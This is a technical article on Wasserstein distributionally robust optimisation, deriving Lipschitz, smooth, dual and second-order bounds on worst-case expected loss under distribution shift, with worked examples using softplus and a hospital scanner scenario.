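# Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation: from a distribution-shift budget to a worst-case risk bound for smooth functions

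## What is being bounded: expected loss, shifted distributions and the Wasserstein ball

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation is a branch of optimisation and statistics for problems where the probability distribution is uncertain. It starts with a known distribution and finds the highest expected loss among all distributions within a chosen distance of it. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Operations researchers developed the method for inventory and investment problems. In machine learning, it bounds how much worse a model can do when its inputs no longer resemble the data it was tested on.

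Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates bone age from X-ray images, and its average loss over a large set of test images is 0.20. The hospital then buys a new scanner, which produces images of similar patients with rather less contrast, and nobody has scored the model on these images. How far above 0.20 can the average loss go? There is no useful answer without a limit on the change, since an unlimited change could include a scanner that returns blank images. To bound the average loss, we need a limit on how much the images have changed and some knowledge of how quickly the loss rises as an image changes.

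Let x be an input, represented as a point in d-dimensional space (for an image, its list of d pixel values). Let f(x) be the model's loss on that input, which is large when the model does badly. The model is fixed, so f is a fixed function. If each input has a correct answer, or label, x can include the label as an extra coordinate, and the distance between points with different labels can be set to infinity. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) treats classification this way, so that only the images can change, not their labels.

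The reference distribution P is the one on which the hospital measured the loss. The risk under P is the expected loss E f(X) when X comes from P. An average over finitely many images only estimates this risk, but the definitions can ignore the estimation error. After the shift, the inputs come from another distribution, Q, and the hospital wants to know the risk under Q.

### How far apart two distributions are

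Picture P and Q as two piles of sand of equal weight. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution for a pair (X, Y) in which X on its own has distribution P and Y on its own has distribution Q. It amounts to a transport plan, since it fixes how much of the sand at each place x goes to each place y. Any two distributions have at least one coupling, the one that draws X and Y independently, and this is usually a wasteful way to move sand. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the best plan:

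Wₚ(P, Q) = ( inf E‖X − Y‖ᵖ )^(1/p),

where the infimum runs over all couplings, ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length, and p is a number from 1 upwards. For p = 1 this is the mean distance that the sand travels. For p = 2 it is the root-mean-square distance, in which long journeys weigh more. The case p = ∞ has its own definition: W∞(P, Q) is the smallest r such that some plan moves no sand farther than r, leaving aside portions of weight zero. Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in 1781 and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942. A best plan always exists, as Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, point out with reference to a theorem in Cédric Villani's textbook on the subject.

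Two distributions of two points each are enough to do the sum by hand. Let P put half its mass at 0 and half at 4 on the number line, and let Q put half at 1 and half at 7. A plan has only one free choice, the amount t of mass that goes from 0 to 1. The remaining ½ − t at 0 must then go to 7. To make the totals at the destinations come out right, ½ − t must go from 4 to 1, and t from 4 to 7. The mean squared distance is

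1·t + 49·(½ − t) + 9·(½ − t) + 9·t = 29 − 48t.

This falls as t grows, so the best choice is the largest possible value, t = ½. Each pile then moves whole to its neighbour on the right, one by a distance of 1 and the other by 3. The cost is 5, so W₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24. The same plan is also best for the other two distances, giving W₁ = 2, the average of 1 and 3, and W∞ = 3.

The order 2 < 2.24 < 3 follows from a general rule that Wₚ never decreases as p grows. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a long survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), gives a short proof using Jensen's inequality. Under any one transport plan, the root-mean-square distance is at least the mean distance, and the largest distance is at least both. So a limit on W∞ is stricter than the same limit on W₂, which is stricter than the same limit on W₁.

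Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give a sense of scale for a problem like the hospital's. They compare a photograph, a copy with less contrast and a third version too dark to show much detail, using each picture's histogram of grey levels, which run from 0 to 255. The W₁ distance from the low-contrast copy is 30.7 levels to the original and 84.0 to the dark version. This ranking matches how similar the pictures look, whereas measures that compare probabilities point by point, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can reverse it. The example uses distributions of pixels within one picture, while the hospital would need distributions of whole images.

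### The ball and the worst-case risk

Assume from now on that E‖X‖² is finite under P. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε is the set of all distributions Q with W₂(P, Q) ≤ ε, and ε is the budget. The worst-case risk is

R(ε) = sup { E f(Y) : Y has distribution Q, W₂(P, Q) ≤ ε }.

At a budget of zero the ball contains only P, so R(0) is the ordinary risk, which is 0.20 for the hospital. A larger budget adds distributions to the ball, so R(ε) can only stay level or rise. People often describe the worst case as an adversary picking the distribution, but a shift can happen without one. A hospital doesn't choose a new scanner to increase the model's loss, and the scanner's images will normally raise the loss by less than the worst case allows.

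R(ε) is often too hard to compute exactly, so we use a certificate, which is a number that is provably at least as large. The term comes from *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015), which uses it for an upper bound, computed from a sample, on the expected cost of a decision on new data. That bound holds with a stated probability over the draw of the sample. When P is known, a certificate for R(ε) doesn't depend on a sample in this way, but it covers the new scanner only if the new images lie within the budget.

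### Shifts as displacements

A ball of distributions is an awkward thing to search. There is a restatement that brings the problem back to individual inputs, and most of the theory of the bound depends on it. Instead of choosing a new distribution, the adversary takes each input X and adds to it a random vector Z, the displacement. Z may depend on X. The claim is that a distribution Q lies in the ball of radius ε exactly when Q is the distribution of X + Z for some Z with E‖Z‖² ≤ ε². It follows that

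R(ε) = sup { E f(X + Z) : E‖Z‖² ≤ ε² }.

*Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) states this for general p and requires only "a suitable probability space". A space is suitable if it carries both X and a random variable U that is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of X.

One direction of the proof is easy. If E‖Z‖² ≤ ε² and Q is the distribution of X + Z, then (X, X + Z) is a coupling of P and Q with mean squared distance E‖Z‖². Since W₂(P, Q)² is the infimum of the mean squared distance over all couplings, W₂(P, Q) ≤ ε and Q lies in the ball.

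For the converse, let Q be in the ball. Some coupling π of P and Q attains the infimum in the definition of W₂, so the mean squared distance under π is at most ε². Blanchet and Murthy use the same fact to turn the search over distributions into a search over couplings within the budget. We still have to construct Y from the given X. Split π into the distribution of its first coordinate, which is P, and the conditional distribution of its second coordinate given the first. Given X, use U to draw Y from the conditional distribution at that value, so that (X, Y) has distribution π. Let Z = Y − X. Then X + Z = Y has distribution Q, and E‖Z‖² is the mean squared distance under π, which is at most ε². This completes the proof. If the infimum were not attained, a Q on the boundary of the ball might require E‖Z‖² slightly above ε².

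In the example above, Z equals 1 when X = 0 and 3 when X = 4, so E Z² = 5. Here Z is a function of X alone, and U is not needed. Now keep the same P, but suppose the new distribution puts a quarter of its mass at 0 and three quarters at 4. Half of the mass at 0 has to move to 4 and the other half has to stay, so when X = 0, Z must depend on U, taking the values 0 and 4 with equal probability. Then E Z² = ¼ × 16 = 4, and W₂ = 2. Gao and Kleywegt show that an adversary facing a sample of N points needs very little of this extra randomness. Whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one in which at most one of the N points splits in two and all the others move whole.

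The restatement also shows that ε limits an average over inputs. An adversary may move every input by ε, or may move 1 input in 100 by 10ε and leave the rest unchanged, since 0.01 × (10ε)² = ε². W∞ rules out the second option. Gao and colleagues give the corresponding W∞ formula for a sample, in which the adversary moves each data point separately to the worst place within the radius. This is the setting of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. Because the W₂ ball contains the W∞ ball of the same radius, a certificate for the W₂ ball also covers the W∞ ball.

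If every input moves by the same vector v, the W₂ distance between the original and shifted distributions is exactly ‖v‖, because every transport plan must move the mean by v, and the root-mean-square distance cannot be less than the distance between the means. Real inputs may be unable to move in some directions; a black pixel, for example, cannot get darker. Bartl and colleagues allow for this by requiring X + Z to stay within the set of possible inputs. If f is also defined outside that set, dropping the requirement gives the adversary more distributions to choose from, so the bound remains true but may become looser.

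### Slope and curvature

Written in terms of the displacement Z instead of the distribution Q, the rise in risk is E[f(X + Z) − f(X)], the average change in f when each input X moves by Z. The largest change a step of a given length can cause depends on how steep f is and how sharply it bends.

The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ holds at every pair of points. In one dimension, L is the slope, ignoring sign, of the steepest straight line joining two points on the graph of f. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a tutorial by Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), describes L the same way. A single very steep stretch anywhere on the graph sets L, even if no input ever lands near it.

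The input gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of f in the coordinates of x. It differs from the gradient that drives training, which one takes in the model's parameters. In one dimension it is the slope of the tangent at x. In more dimensions it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. The root-mean-square gradient is

G = ( E‖∇f(X)‖² )^½, with X drawn from P.

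In one dimension, G is the root mean square of the loss's slope over inputs drawn from P. Steep regions where P puts no inputs don't affect G. For a differentiable loss, G is at most L and can be far smaller. G uses squared slopes to match the squared distances in W₂. Bartl and colleagues prove that, if the gradient is continuous and grows at most linearly with the size of the input, G is exactly the initial rate at which R(ε) increases as the budget ε rises from zero.

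A loss f is β-smooth if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖ for all x and y. In one dimension, this means the slope of the graph changes by at most β per unit of distance along the axis. Equivalently, for any point on the graph, the whole graph lies between the two parabolas that touch it at that point with the same slope and have second derivatives β and −β.

These constants can differ wildly for the same function. Take again the P with half its mass at 0 and half at 4.

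- For f(x) = x²/2 the slope at x is x itself. It grows without limit, so there is no finite L, yet β = 1 and G = √((0 + 16)/2) ≈ 2.83.
- For f(x) = √(1 + x²), which looks like a parabola near zero and like a straight line far out, L and β are both 1, while G is about 0.69.
- The ripple f(x) = sin(100x)/100 never strays more than 0.01 from zero and has L = 1, but its bends are sharp and β = 100.
- The absolute value |x| has L = 1 and no β at all, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at the origin.

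A loss that counts mistakes, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, is worse still. Neither constant exists for it, and its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so G would not reveal a mistake just across the boundary. Bounds from slope and curvature therefore apply to smooth losses, such as those people use in training, and not directly to error rates.

### Evaluating a model and training one

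R(ε) is a property of a model that already exists. One could also ask which model has the smallest R(ε). If the parameters are θ and the loss is f_θ, this second problem is

min over θ of sup { E f_θ(X + Z) : E‖Z‖² ≤ ε² },

and it is the optimisation that gives the field its name. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues describes it as a zero-sum game between the decision-maker and an opponent who chooses the distribution. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues calls the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem" and gives it a large share of its pages, since any method for the whole problem must deal with it in some form. A risk bound is a bound on the inner problem alone. The hospital can have one without retraining anything. Blanchet and Murthy had a purpose of this sort when they bounded an insurer's probability of ruin: they computed with Brownian motion, a convenient stand-in for the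 real flow of claims, and used the ball to cover the error in the stand-in.

Keeping the two apart also matters for a statistical reason. The average loss over a fresh sample is an unbiased estimate of the risk if the loss function was fixed in advance, but it tends to understate the risk if the loss function was chosen because it had the lowest average on that sample. The 2019 tutorial explains this effect, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The hospital's figure of 0.20 is a fair starting point only if the test images were not used to choose the model.

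Still, the same quantities appear on both sides. Gao and colleagues show that, for a broad class of smooth losses, the training problem is asymptotically equivalent to minimising the average loss plus a penalty. In the W₂ case the penalty is ε times the sample version of G, so training this way deliberately reduces the model's G.

### Where the method came from

Histories of distributionally robust optimisation usually start with Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*. A newsvendor must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing the demand, and loses money on both unsold copies and missed sales. Scarf assumed that the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that does best under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance.

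For decades most work followed this pattern, using sets of distributions that share certain moments (averages of powers, such as the mean and the variance). But very different distributions can have the same moments. Gao and Kleywegt call it a "curious assumption" that someone would know the moments exactly and nothing else. They also cite a finding that Scarf's worst case is a demand distribution with only two possible values, so the order that guards against it does poorly under more likely conditions. More data does not fix this, because the set still contains implausible distributions however precisely the moments are known. A ball around a reference distribution, by contrast, has a radius that can shrink as evidence comes in.

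Georg Pflug and David Wozabal introduced Wasserstein balls for this purpose in 2007, in a study of investment portfolios with finitely many possible outcomes. *A Framework for Optimization under Ambiguity* (Wozabal, 2008) used balls around a general reference measure. The resulting optimisation was infinite-dimensional, and Wozabal replaced it with finite problems, but these were non-convex, so a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally best. In a journal paper published in 2018, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that, for many losses of practical interest, the worst case over a W₁ ball around a sample is the value of a finite convex program, for which standard software finds the global optimum.

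Two further papers, whose first drafts appeared within days of each other in 2016, extended the theory using duality, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number, the penalty for moving probability. Blanchet and Murthy (2019) allowed almost any transport cost, and Gao and Kleywegt (2023) allowed any Wasserstein distance with finite p. Both papers also removed the requirement that the reference distribution be the empirical distribution of a sample.

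## Deriving the bound from slope and curvature

In terms of displacements, the worst-case risk is R(ε) = sup { E f(X + Z) : E‖Z‖² ≤ ε² }. We can therefore bound R(ε) by taking any inequality that limits how much f changes when a single input x moves by z, and averaging it over X. The Lipschitz constant gives the simplest such inequality. Using the gradient at x as well gives a much tighter bound for small budgets. A dual formula gives R(ε) exactly, but requires solving a maximisation at every input.

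As a running example, let f(x) = log(1 + eˣ), the softplus function, let X be a standard normal variable, and let the budget be ε = 0.2. Softplus is the logistic loss, a common training loss for binary classifiers, when x is the amount by which the model's score favours the wrong class. The loss is close to x when x is large and the model is confidently wrong, and close to zero when x is very negative and the model is confidently right. The mean loss before any shift, E f(X), is about 0.806. With this budget, the inputs can move by a root-mean-square distance of up to one fifth of their standard deviation.

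### The Lipschitz bound

By the definition of L, f(X + Z) − f(X) ≤ L‖Z‖ whatever values X and Z take. Now take expectations. The mean of ‖Z‖ is at most its root mean square, and the budget keeps the root mean square at or below ε, so

E f(X + Z) ≤ E f(X) + L·E‖Z‖ ≤ E f(X) + L·(E‖Z‖²)^½ ≤ E f(X) + Lε.

The right-hand side does not depend on Z. Taking the supremum over all displacements within the budget gives the Lipschitz bound:

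R(ε) ≤ E f(X) + Lε.

The slope of softplus at x is the sigmoid function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). As x increases, the slope rises from near 0 and approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so L = 1. By this bound, the mean loss can rise by at most 0.20, from 0.806 to 1.006.

For a given budget, computing the bound requires only the mean loss and L. The bound holds for every budget and reference distribution, even if f has corners, as |x| does. For softplus, though, the steepest part of the graph lies far to the right, where a standard normal variable almost never takes values.

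The proof used the budget only to conclude that E‖Z‖ ≤ ε, so the same bound covers the larger W₁ ball, where it can be exact. Gao and colleagues prove that, for linear models with a class of losses that includes the logistic loss, the worst-case rise over a W₁ ball around a sample equals the Lipschitz constant times the radius. For softplus, we can approach the bound by moving a fraction q of the inputs a distance ε/q to the right. The mean distance is ε for any q. When q is tiny, these inputs move so far that the slope is close to 1 over nearly all of the distance, and the mean loss rises by nearly ε. This shift falls outside the W₂ ball because its root-mean-square distance is ε/√q, which is over the budget. In the W₂ ball, a fraction q can move only ε/√q, which adds at most q·Lε/√q = Lε√q to the mean loss. So for softplus the figure of 0.20 is exact for W₁ but loose for W₂.

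### The smooth bound

Suppose now that f is β-smooth. Go from x to x + z in a straight line and add up the slope along the way:

f(x + z) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tz)·z dt = ∇f(x)·z + ∫₀¹ [∇f(x + tz) − ∇f(x)]·z dt.

The points x and x + tz are t‖z‖ apart, so β-smoothness limits the length of the bracket to βt‖z‖. The size of the last integral is therefore at most ∫₀¹ βt‖z‖² dt = β‖z‖²/2. This gives Taylor's inequality in both directions:

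−β‖z‖²/2 ≤ f(x + z) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·z ≤ β‖z‖²/2.

For the upper bound on R(ε), put X and Z into the right-hand inequality and take expectations:

E f(X + Z) ≤ E f(X) + E[∇f(X)·Z] + (β/2)·E‖Z‖².

The last term is at most βε²/2. For the middle term we use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice, once for vectors and once for expectations:

E[∇f(X)·Z] ≤ E[‖∇f(X)‖·‖Z‖] ≤ (E‖∇f(X)‖²)^½ · (E‖Z‖²)^½ ≤ Gε.

Together these give the smooth bound:

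R(ε) ≤ E f(X) + εG + βε²/2.

To see how much this overstates the worst case, it is enough to try one good displacement. Assume G > 0 and let Z = ε∇f(X)/G, which moves each input uphill in proportion to the gradient there. It uses exactly the whole budget, since E‖Z‖² = ε²·E‖∇f(X)‖²/G² = ε². It also makes the middle term as large as possible, since E[∇f(X)·Z] = ε·E‖∇f(X)‖²/G = εG. The left-hand side of Taylor's inequality then gives

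R(ε) ≥ E f(X) + εG − βε²/2.

So R(ε) lies in a band of width βε² centred on E f(X) + εG. (If G = 0, the upper bound still holds and R(ε) ≥ E f(X) is obvious.) If the loss is convex, it lies above its tangents, so we can drop the term −βε²/2 from the lower bound, which halves the width of the band.

Neither end of the band can be improved without more information about f. For f(x) = β‖x‖²/2, we have G = β(E‖X‖²)^½, and the displacement above raises the risk by exactly εG + βε²/2, the upper end. The function f(x) = −β‖x‖²/2 has the same G and β, but for ε ≤ G/β the largest possible rise is εG − βε²/2, the lower end.

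For softplus we need G and β. The derivative of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), which is largest at x = 0, where s = ½, so β = ¼. The number G² is E s(X)², an integral with no simple closed form, but we can check it by hand. Since s′ = s − s²,

E s(X)² = E s(X) − E s′(X).

The first term on the right is exactly ½, because s(−x) = 1 − s(x) and X is symmetric about zero. We estimate the second term, E s′(X), with a sum. At x = 0, ½, 1, 1½, 2, 2½ and 3, the products of s′ and the normal density are 0.0997, 0.0827, 0.0476, 0.0193, 0.0057, 0.0012 and 0.0002. We count every product except the one at zero twice, to include the negative side, and multiply the total by the spacing of ½ to get E s′(X) ≈ 0.2066. So G² ≈ 0.2934 and G ≈ 0.542.

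With ε = 0.2, εG ≈ 0.1083 and βε²/2 = 0.005. The smooth bound on the rise is 0.1133, a little over half the Lipschitz figure, and the lower bound is 0.1033. Because softplus is convex, we can raise the lower bound to 0.1083.

Gao and colleagues published bounds of the same kind, also valid at every radius, for the case where P is a sample. For W₂ and a β-smooth loss, their remainder is βε², twice the one above. They use the mean-value theorem, which replaces the integral along the path with the gradient at one unknown point on it, and that gradient could differ from ∇f(x) by as much as β‖z‖. Integrating accounts for the gradient's gradual change from ∇f(x) along the path, which halves the constant. For softplus, their version gives 0.1183. But their result also covers rougher losses, whose gradient changes by up to a constant times ‖z‖^κ over a distance ‖z‖, for some κ between 0 and 1. The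 remainder is then of order ε^(1+κ) instead of ε².

The smooth bound requires two quantities besides the mean loss, G and β. G is an average over the reference distribution, so we can estimate it from the same data as the loss. β, like L, is a maximum over all inputs. If x includes a label that must stay fixed, Z has no component in that direction and ∇f means the gradient in the remaining coordinates. Both upper bounds then hold unchanged, but the lower bound also requires the uphill displacement to lead to possible inputs.

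### One bound from both

Both upper bounds hold at every ε, so we can take the smaller of the two. The smooth bound contains an ε² term, so it exceeds the Lipschitz bound when ε is large enough. For softplus, they cross at ε = 2(L − G)/β ≈ 3.67. A slightly different argument gives a tighter bound than either.

Fix a displacement Z and let the inputs travel gradually, so that at time t they are at X + tZ. The mean loss then changes at the rate

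(d/dt) E f(X + tZ) = E[∇f(X + tZ)·Z] ≤ ε·(E‖∇f(X + tZ)‖²)^½,

again by Cauchy–Schwarz. The root-mean-square gradient on the right can't exceed L. It also can't exceed G + βtε, because it starts at G and the gradient at each input has changed by at most βt‖Z‖. Integrating over t from 0 to 1, and writing u for tε, we get

R(ε) ≤ E f(X) + ∫₀^ε min(L, G + βu) du.

The combined bound equals the smooth bound up to ε = (L − G)/β, then continues as a straight line with slope L. For softplus, the change comes at ε of about 1.83. At ε = 4, the Lipschitz bound on the rise is 4, the smooth bound is 4.17 and the combined bound is 3.58.

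Bartl and colleagues also compute the derivative of R at positive radii, for losses whose gradient grows more slowly than the distance from the origin. The derivative equals the root-mean-square gradient under the worst-case distribution at that radius, or the largest such value if several distributions tie. In the integrand, G is therefore the rate at which R first rises, and β limits how quickly that rate can increase as the inputs move to where the loss is steeper.

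### The exact dual formula

The bounds so far replace f by a few constants. To keep all of f we can change the rules for the adversary. Instead of a budget, let there be a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of squared distance. At an input x, the best the adversary can do after paying is

φ_λ(x) = sup_z [ f(z) − λ‖z − x‖² ].

The dual formula states that

R(ε) = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λε² + E φ_λ(X) }.

The right-hand side requires a separate maximisation for each input. However, the only distribution it involves is P, as Blanchet and Murthy stress, and we can usually sample from P.

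One half of the formula is easy. Take any λ ≥ 0 and any Z within the budget. The point X + Z is one of the candidates in the supremum that defines φ_λ(X), so

f(X + Z) ≤ φ_λ(X) + λ‖Z‖².

Taking expectations,

E f(X + Z) ≤ E φ_λ(X) + λ·E‖Z‖² ≤ E φ_λ(X) + λε².

Since this holds for every allowed Z, it also holds for the supremum, so R(ε) ≤ λε² + E φ_λ(X) for every λ. This half of the duality result, called weak duality, is enough for a certificate. A poor choice of λ makes the certificate looser, but it is still valid.

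Equality takes more work. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a short proof. Write ρ = ε² and regard the worst-case risk as a function of ρ, say V(ρ) = R(√ρ). This function is concave. If one displacement has mean squared length ρ₁ and another ρ₂, the adversary can toss a coin to decide which to use; the mean squared length is then the average of ρ₁ and ρ₂, and the risk is the average of the two risks. A finite concave function lies below all of its tangent lines and, at each ρ > 0, touches one of them. Since V never decreases, the tangents have slopes λ ≥ 0, and the lowest line of slope λ that stays above V has height sup over ρ′ of [V(ρ′) − λρ′] at zero. Hence

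V(ρ) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + sup over ρ′ ≥ 0 of [V(ρ′) − λρ′] }.

The inner supremum runs over all budgets, so it is the supremum of E[f(X + Z) − λ‖Z‖²] over displacements Z of any length. Without a shared budget, the displacement at one input doesn't restrict the displacement at another. We can therefore maximise separately at each input, which gives E φ_λ(X).

Only the final step, which replaces one joint maximisation with many separate ones, can fail. The separate moves must together form a random vector with a well-defined distribution, and for sufficiently pathological functions they might not. Zhang and colleagues call this requirement the interchangeability principle, and show that the dual formula holds for all ε > 0 exactly when the principle holds for every λ > 0. For Wasserstein distances of finite order on ordinary d-dimensional space, the principle holds whenever f is measurable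 and E f(X) is not −∞.

Earlier proofs made stronger assumptions. Blanchet and Murthy require f to have a finite mean under P and to be upper semicontinuous, which allows jumps as long as f takes the higher value at the jump, but their proof also covers spaces of random paths. Gao and Kleywegt construct a nearly worst-case distribution directly, without using the theory of infinite-dimensional optimisation. A β-smooth loss meets these conditions because it is continuous and grows no faster than a multiple of ‖x‖², whose mean we have assumed to be finite.

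The one exception is ε = 0, where the dual formula can fail. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the loss is 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else, and P puts all its mass at the origin. Then R(0) = 0, but R(ε) = 1 for every positive ε, because any movement away from the origin makes the loss 1. The dual formula gives 1 even at ε = 0. For a continuous loss, the formula can fail this way only if the loss grows too fast, and a β-smooth loss does not.

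The formula also applies to losses without slope or curvature constants, such as a count of mistakes. Let A be a closed set of inputs the model gets wrong, and let f be 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. Blanchet and Murthy show that φ_λ(x) is then 1 − λ·dist(x, A)², or zero if that is negative, where dist is the distance to the nearest point of A. Suppose X is standard normal again and the model errs whenever x ≥ 1, so its error rate is 15.9%. Minimising over λ for ε = 0.2 gives a worst-case error rate of about 38%. The same budget raises the mean softplus loss by at most 14%.

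### Recovering the smooth bound from the dual

For a β-smooth loss we can bound φ_λ without solving the maximisation. Take λ > β/2 and write z = x + v. Taylor's inequality gives

f(x + v) − λ‖v‖² ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·v − (λ − β/2)‖v‖².

The right-hand side is a downward-opening parabola in v, with its maximum at v = ∇f(x)/(2λ − β). Putting this in,

φ_λ(x) ≤ f(x) + ‖∇f(x)‖² / (4(λ − β/2)).

Average over X, add λε², and write μ for λ − β/2:

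R(ε) ≤ E f(X) + βε²/2 + με² + G²/(4μ).

The sum of the last two terms is smallest at μ = G/(2ε), where each equals εG/2. Setting λ = β/2 + G/(2ε) in the dual therefore recovers the smooth bound, E f(X) + εG + βε²/2.

The smooth bound is loose because it assumes the maximum curvature β at every input. For softplus, its dual multiplier is 0.125 + 0.542/0.4 ≈ 1.48. Solving the inner maximisation numerically for the real function gives an optimal multiplier of about 1.45 and an exact worst-case rise of 0.1122, so the smooth bound of 0.1133 is about 1% too high. The inner maximisation is harder to solve for a trained network, because the loss may have many local maxima in thousands of dimensions.

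### Expansions for small budgets

Much of the literature expands R(ε) around ε = 0 instead of bounding it. The first-order expansion is E f(X) + εG + o(ε), where o(ε) is an error that, divided by ε, goes to zero as ε does. The gradient penalty of Gao and colleagues is based on this expansion, with a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows and may depend on the data. Bartl and colleagues prove the same expansion for a general reference distribution by showing that R has slope G at ε = 0. Like the proof above, theirs uses Cauchy–Schwarz (or its generalisation, Hölder's inequality) for the upper estimate and a step along the gradient for the lower one. They do not assume any β, so they show that the error is o(ε) but give no formula for its size.

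For W₁, even the limit can be different. Bartl and colleagues take f(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, with all of P's mass at zero. The gradient there is zero, so the first-order term should vanish, but the adversary can move a fraction ε of the mass to the point 1. This moves the mass a mean distance of ε and raises the risk by ε. In the W₂ ball of the same radius, the largest possible rise is ε².

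Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that the initial slope is worth studying in its own right as a measure of how fragile a decision is. The slope depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. For smooth divergences, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss, which measures how much the loss varies between inputs. For W₂, the slope is G, which measures how much the loss varies when an input moves. A model with nearly the same loss on every image could have a small standard deviation but a large G if the loss oscillates rapidly as the image changes.

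The decision with the lower expected cost can also be more sensitive to distribution shift. Suppose the hospital can choose between its present model, with a mean loss of 0.20 and G = 0.5, and another with a mean loss of 0.22 and G = 0.3. To first order, their worst-case risks are equal at ε = 0.1, and the second model's is lower beyond that. With β = ¼ for both, the smooth bounds confirm that the second model is better at ε = 0.2, where its worst-case risk is at most 0.285 and the first model's is at least 0.295. At ε = 0.11, the first-order difference is only 0.002, smaller than the combined uncertainty of 0.003, so the bounds don't determine which model is better.

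The next term in the expansion involves curvature. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives it exactly. For an expected loss and the W₂ ball, the result is

R(ε) = E f(X) + εG + (ε²/2)·E[T·∇²f(X)T] + o(ε²), with T = ∇f(X)/G,

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. Instead of the largest curvature anywhere, the formula has the average curvature in the direction of the gradient, with more weight on inputs where the loss is steep. It improves on a second-order upper estimate by Bartl and colleagues, which covers only Wasserstein distances of order above 2.

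The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. P must have no atoms (single points with positive probability), which excludes the empirical distribution of any finite sample. The gradient must be bounded away from zero. For an expected loss, Sauldubois meets the remaining condition by requiring f to be strongly concave where P has its mass, meaning that its graph bends downwards by at least a fixed amount. Softplus fails the concavity and gradient conditions because it bends upwards and its slope approaches zero on the left.

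For a β-smooth loss with continuous second derivatives and G > 0, though, the W₂ formula follows from the bounds already proved, with none of these conditions. For each small ε, pick a displacement Z within the budget whose risk is within ε³ of R(ε). By the smooth lower bound, Z must raise the risk by at least εG − βε²/2 − ε³. By Taylor's inequality, it raises the risk by at most E[∇f(X)·Z] + βε²/2. Hence E[∇f(X)·Z] ≥ εG − βε² − ε³. Now compare Z/ε with T. Both have a mean squared length of at most 1, so

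E‖Z/ε − T‖² ≤ 2 − 2·E[∇f(X)·Z]/(εG) ≤ 2(βε + ε²)/G.

The right-hand side goes to zero, so every nearly optimal displacement approaches εT. In the second-order expansion of f(X + Z), the gradient term contributes at most εG. The curvature term, divided by ε², tends to ½·E[T·∇²f(X)T], because the second derivatives are continuous and never exceed β in size. R(ε) is therefore at most the value given by the formula, up to o(ε²), and using εT as the displacement gives the matching lower bound.

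For softplus, E[T·∇²f(X)T] equals E[s(X)²·s′(X)]/G² ≈ 0.199, which is below the maximum curvature of 0.25. This makes the second-order term 0.0040 and the estimated rise 0.1123.

| Formula for the rise in risk | What it needs besides P | Softplus, ε = 0.2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lε | L | 0.2000 | upper bound at every ε |
| εG + βε²/2 | G, β | 0.1133 | upper bound at every ε |
| Dual formula, best λ | f at all inputs | 0.1122 | exact at every ε > 0 |
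| εG + (ε²/2)·E[T·∇²f(X)T] | gradients and second derivatives at inputs from P | 0.1123 | approximation for small ε |
| εG | G | 0.1083 | approximation for small ε |
| εG − βε²/2 | G, β | 0.1033 | lower bound at every ε |

The first-order estimate of 0.1083 is below the exact rise of 0.1122, so it is not a valid certificate even in this mild example. The second-order estimate is just above the exact value here, but it is not an upper bound in general either. If all of P is at x = −3, where softplus is nearly flat, and ε = 2, the second-order formula gives a rise of 0.185. Moving all the mass from −3 to −1 is within the budget and raises the loss by 0.265. The formula uses only the slope and curvature at −3, so it misses how much steeper the function becomes between −3 and −1. The smooth bound allows for this steepening through β and gives 0.595, which is valid but loose.

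The range of ε over which an expansion is accurate depends on the problem. Sauldubois compares the approximations with a worst case computed by neural networks, and finds that the linear one deviates substantially once the radius passes 0.25, while the second-order one remains close. In that experiment, the loss for each outcome also depends on an average over the whole distribution, so the quantity is not an ordinary expected loss. The 0.25 threshold also depends on the units of the inputs. A β-smooth loss allows a better test, because the first-order estimate is off by at most βε²/2, which is less than a tenth of εG whenever ε < G/(5β). For softplus, this means a budget below 0.43.

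## The adversary's best move, and when it is a constant shift

We can stress-test a model by running it on test inputs shifted by the displacement that raises the risk most. The simplest displacement is a constant shift, which adds the same vector to every input. The best constant shift raises the risk as much as any displacement within the budget if the loss is linear. If the loss is curved, it may raise the risk nearly as much as the best displacement or hardly at all, depending on how much the input gradient varies between inputs.

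### Linear losses

Let f(x) = a·x for some vector a ≠ 0. A displacement Z adds a·Z to the loss, so the rise in risk is a·E Z, whatever P is. For Z within the budget,

a·E Z ≤ ‖a‖·‖E Z‖ ≤ ‖a‖·(E‖Z‖²)^½ ≤ ε‖a‖.

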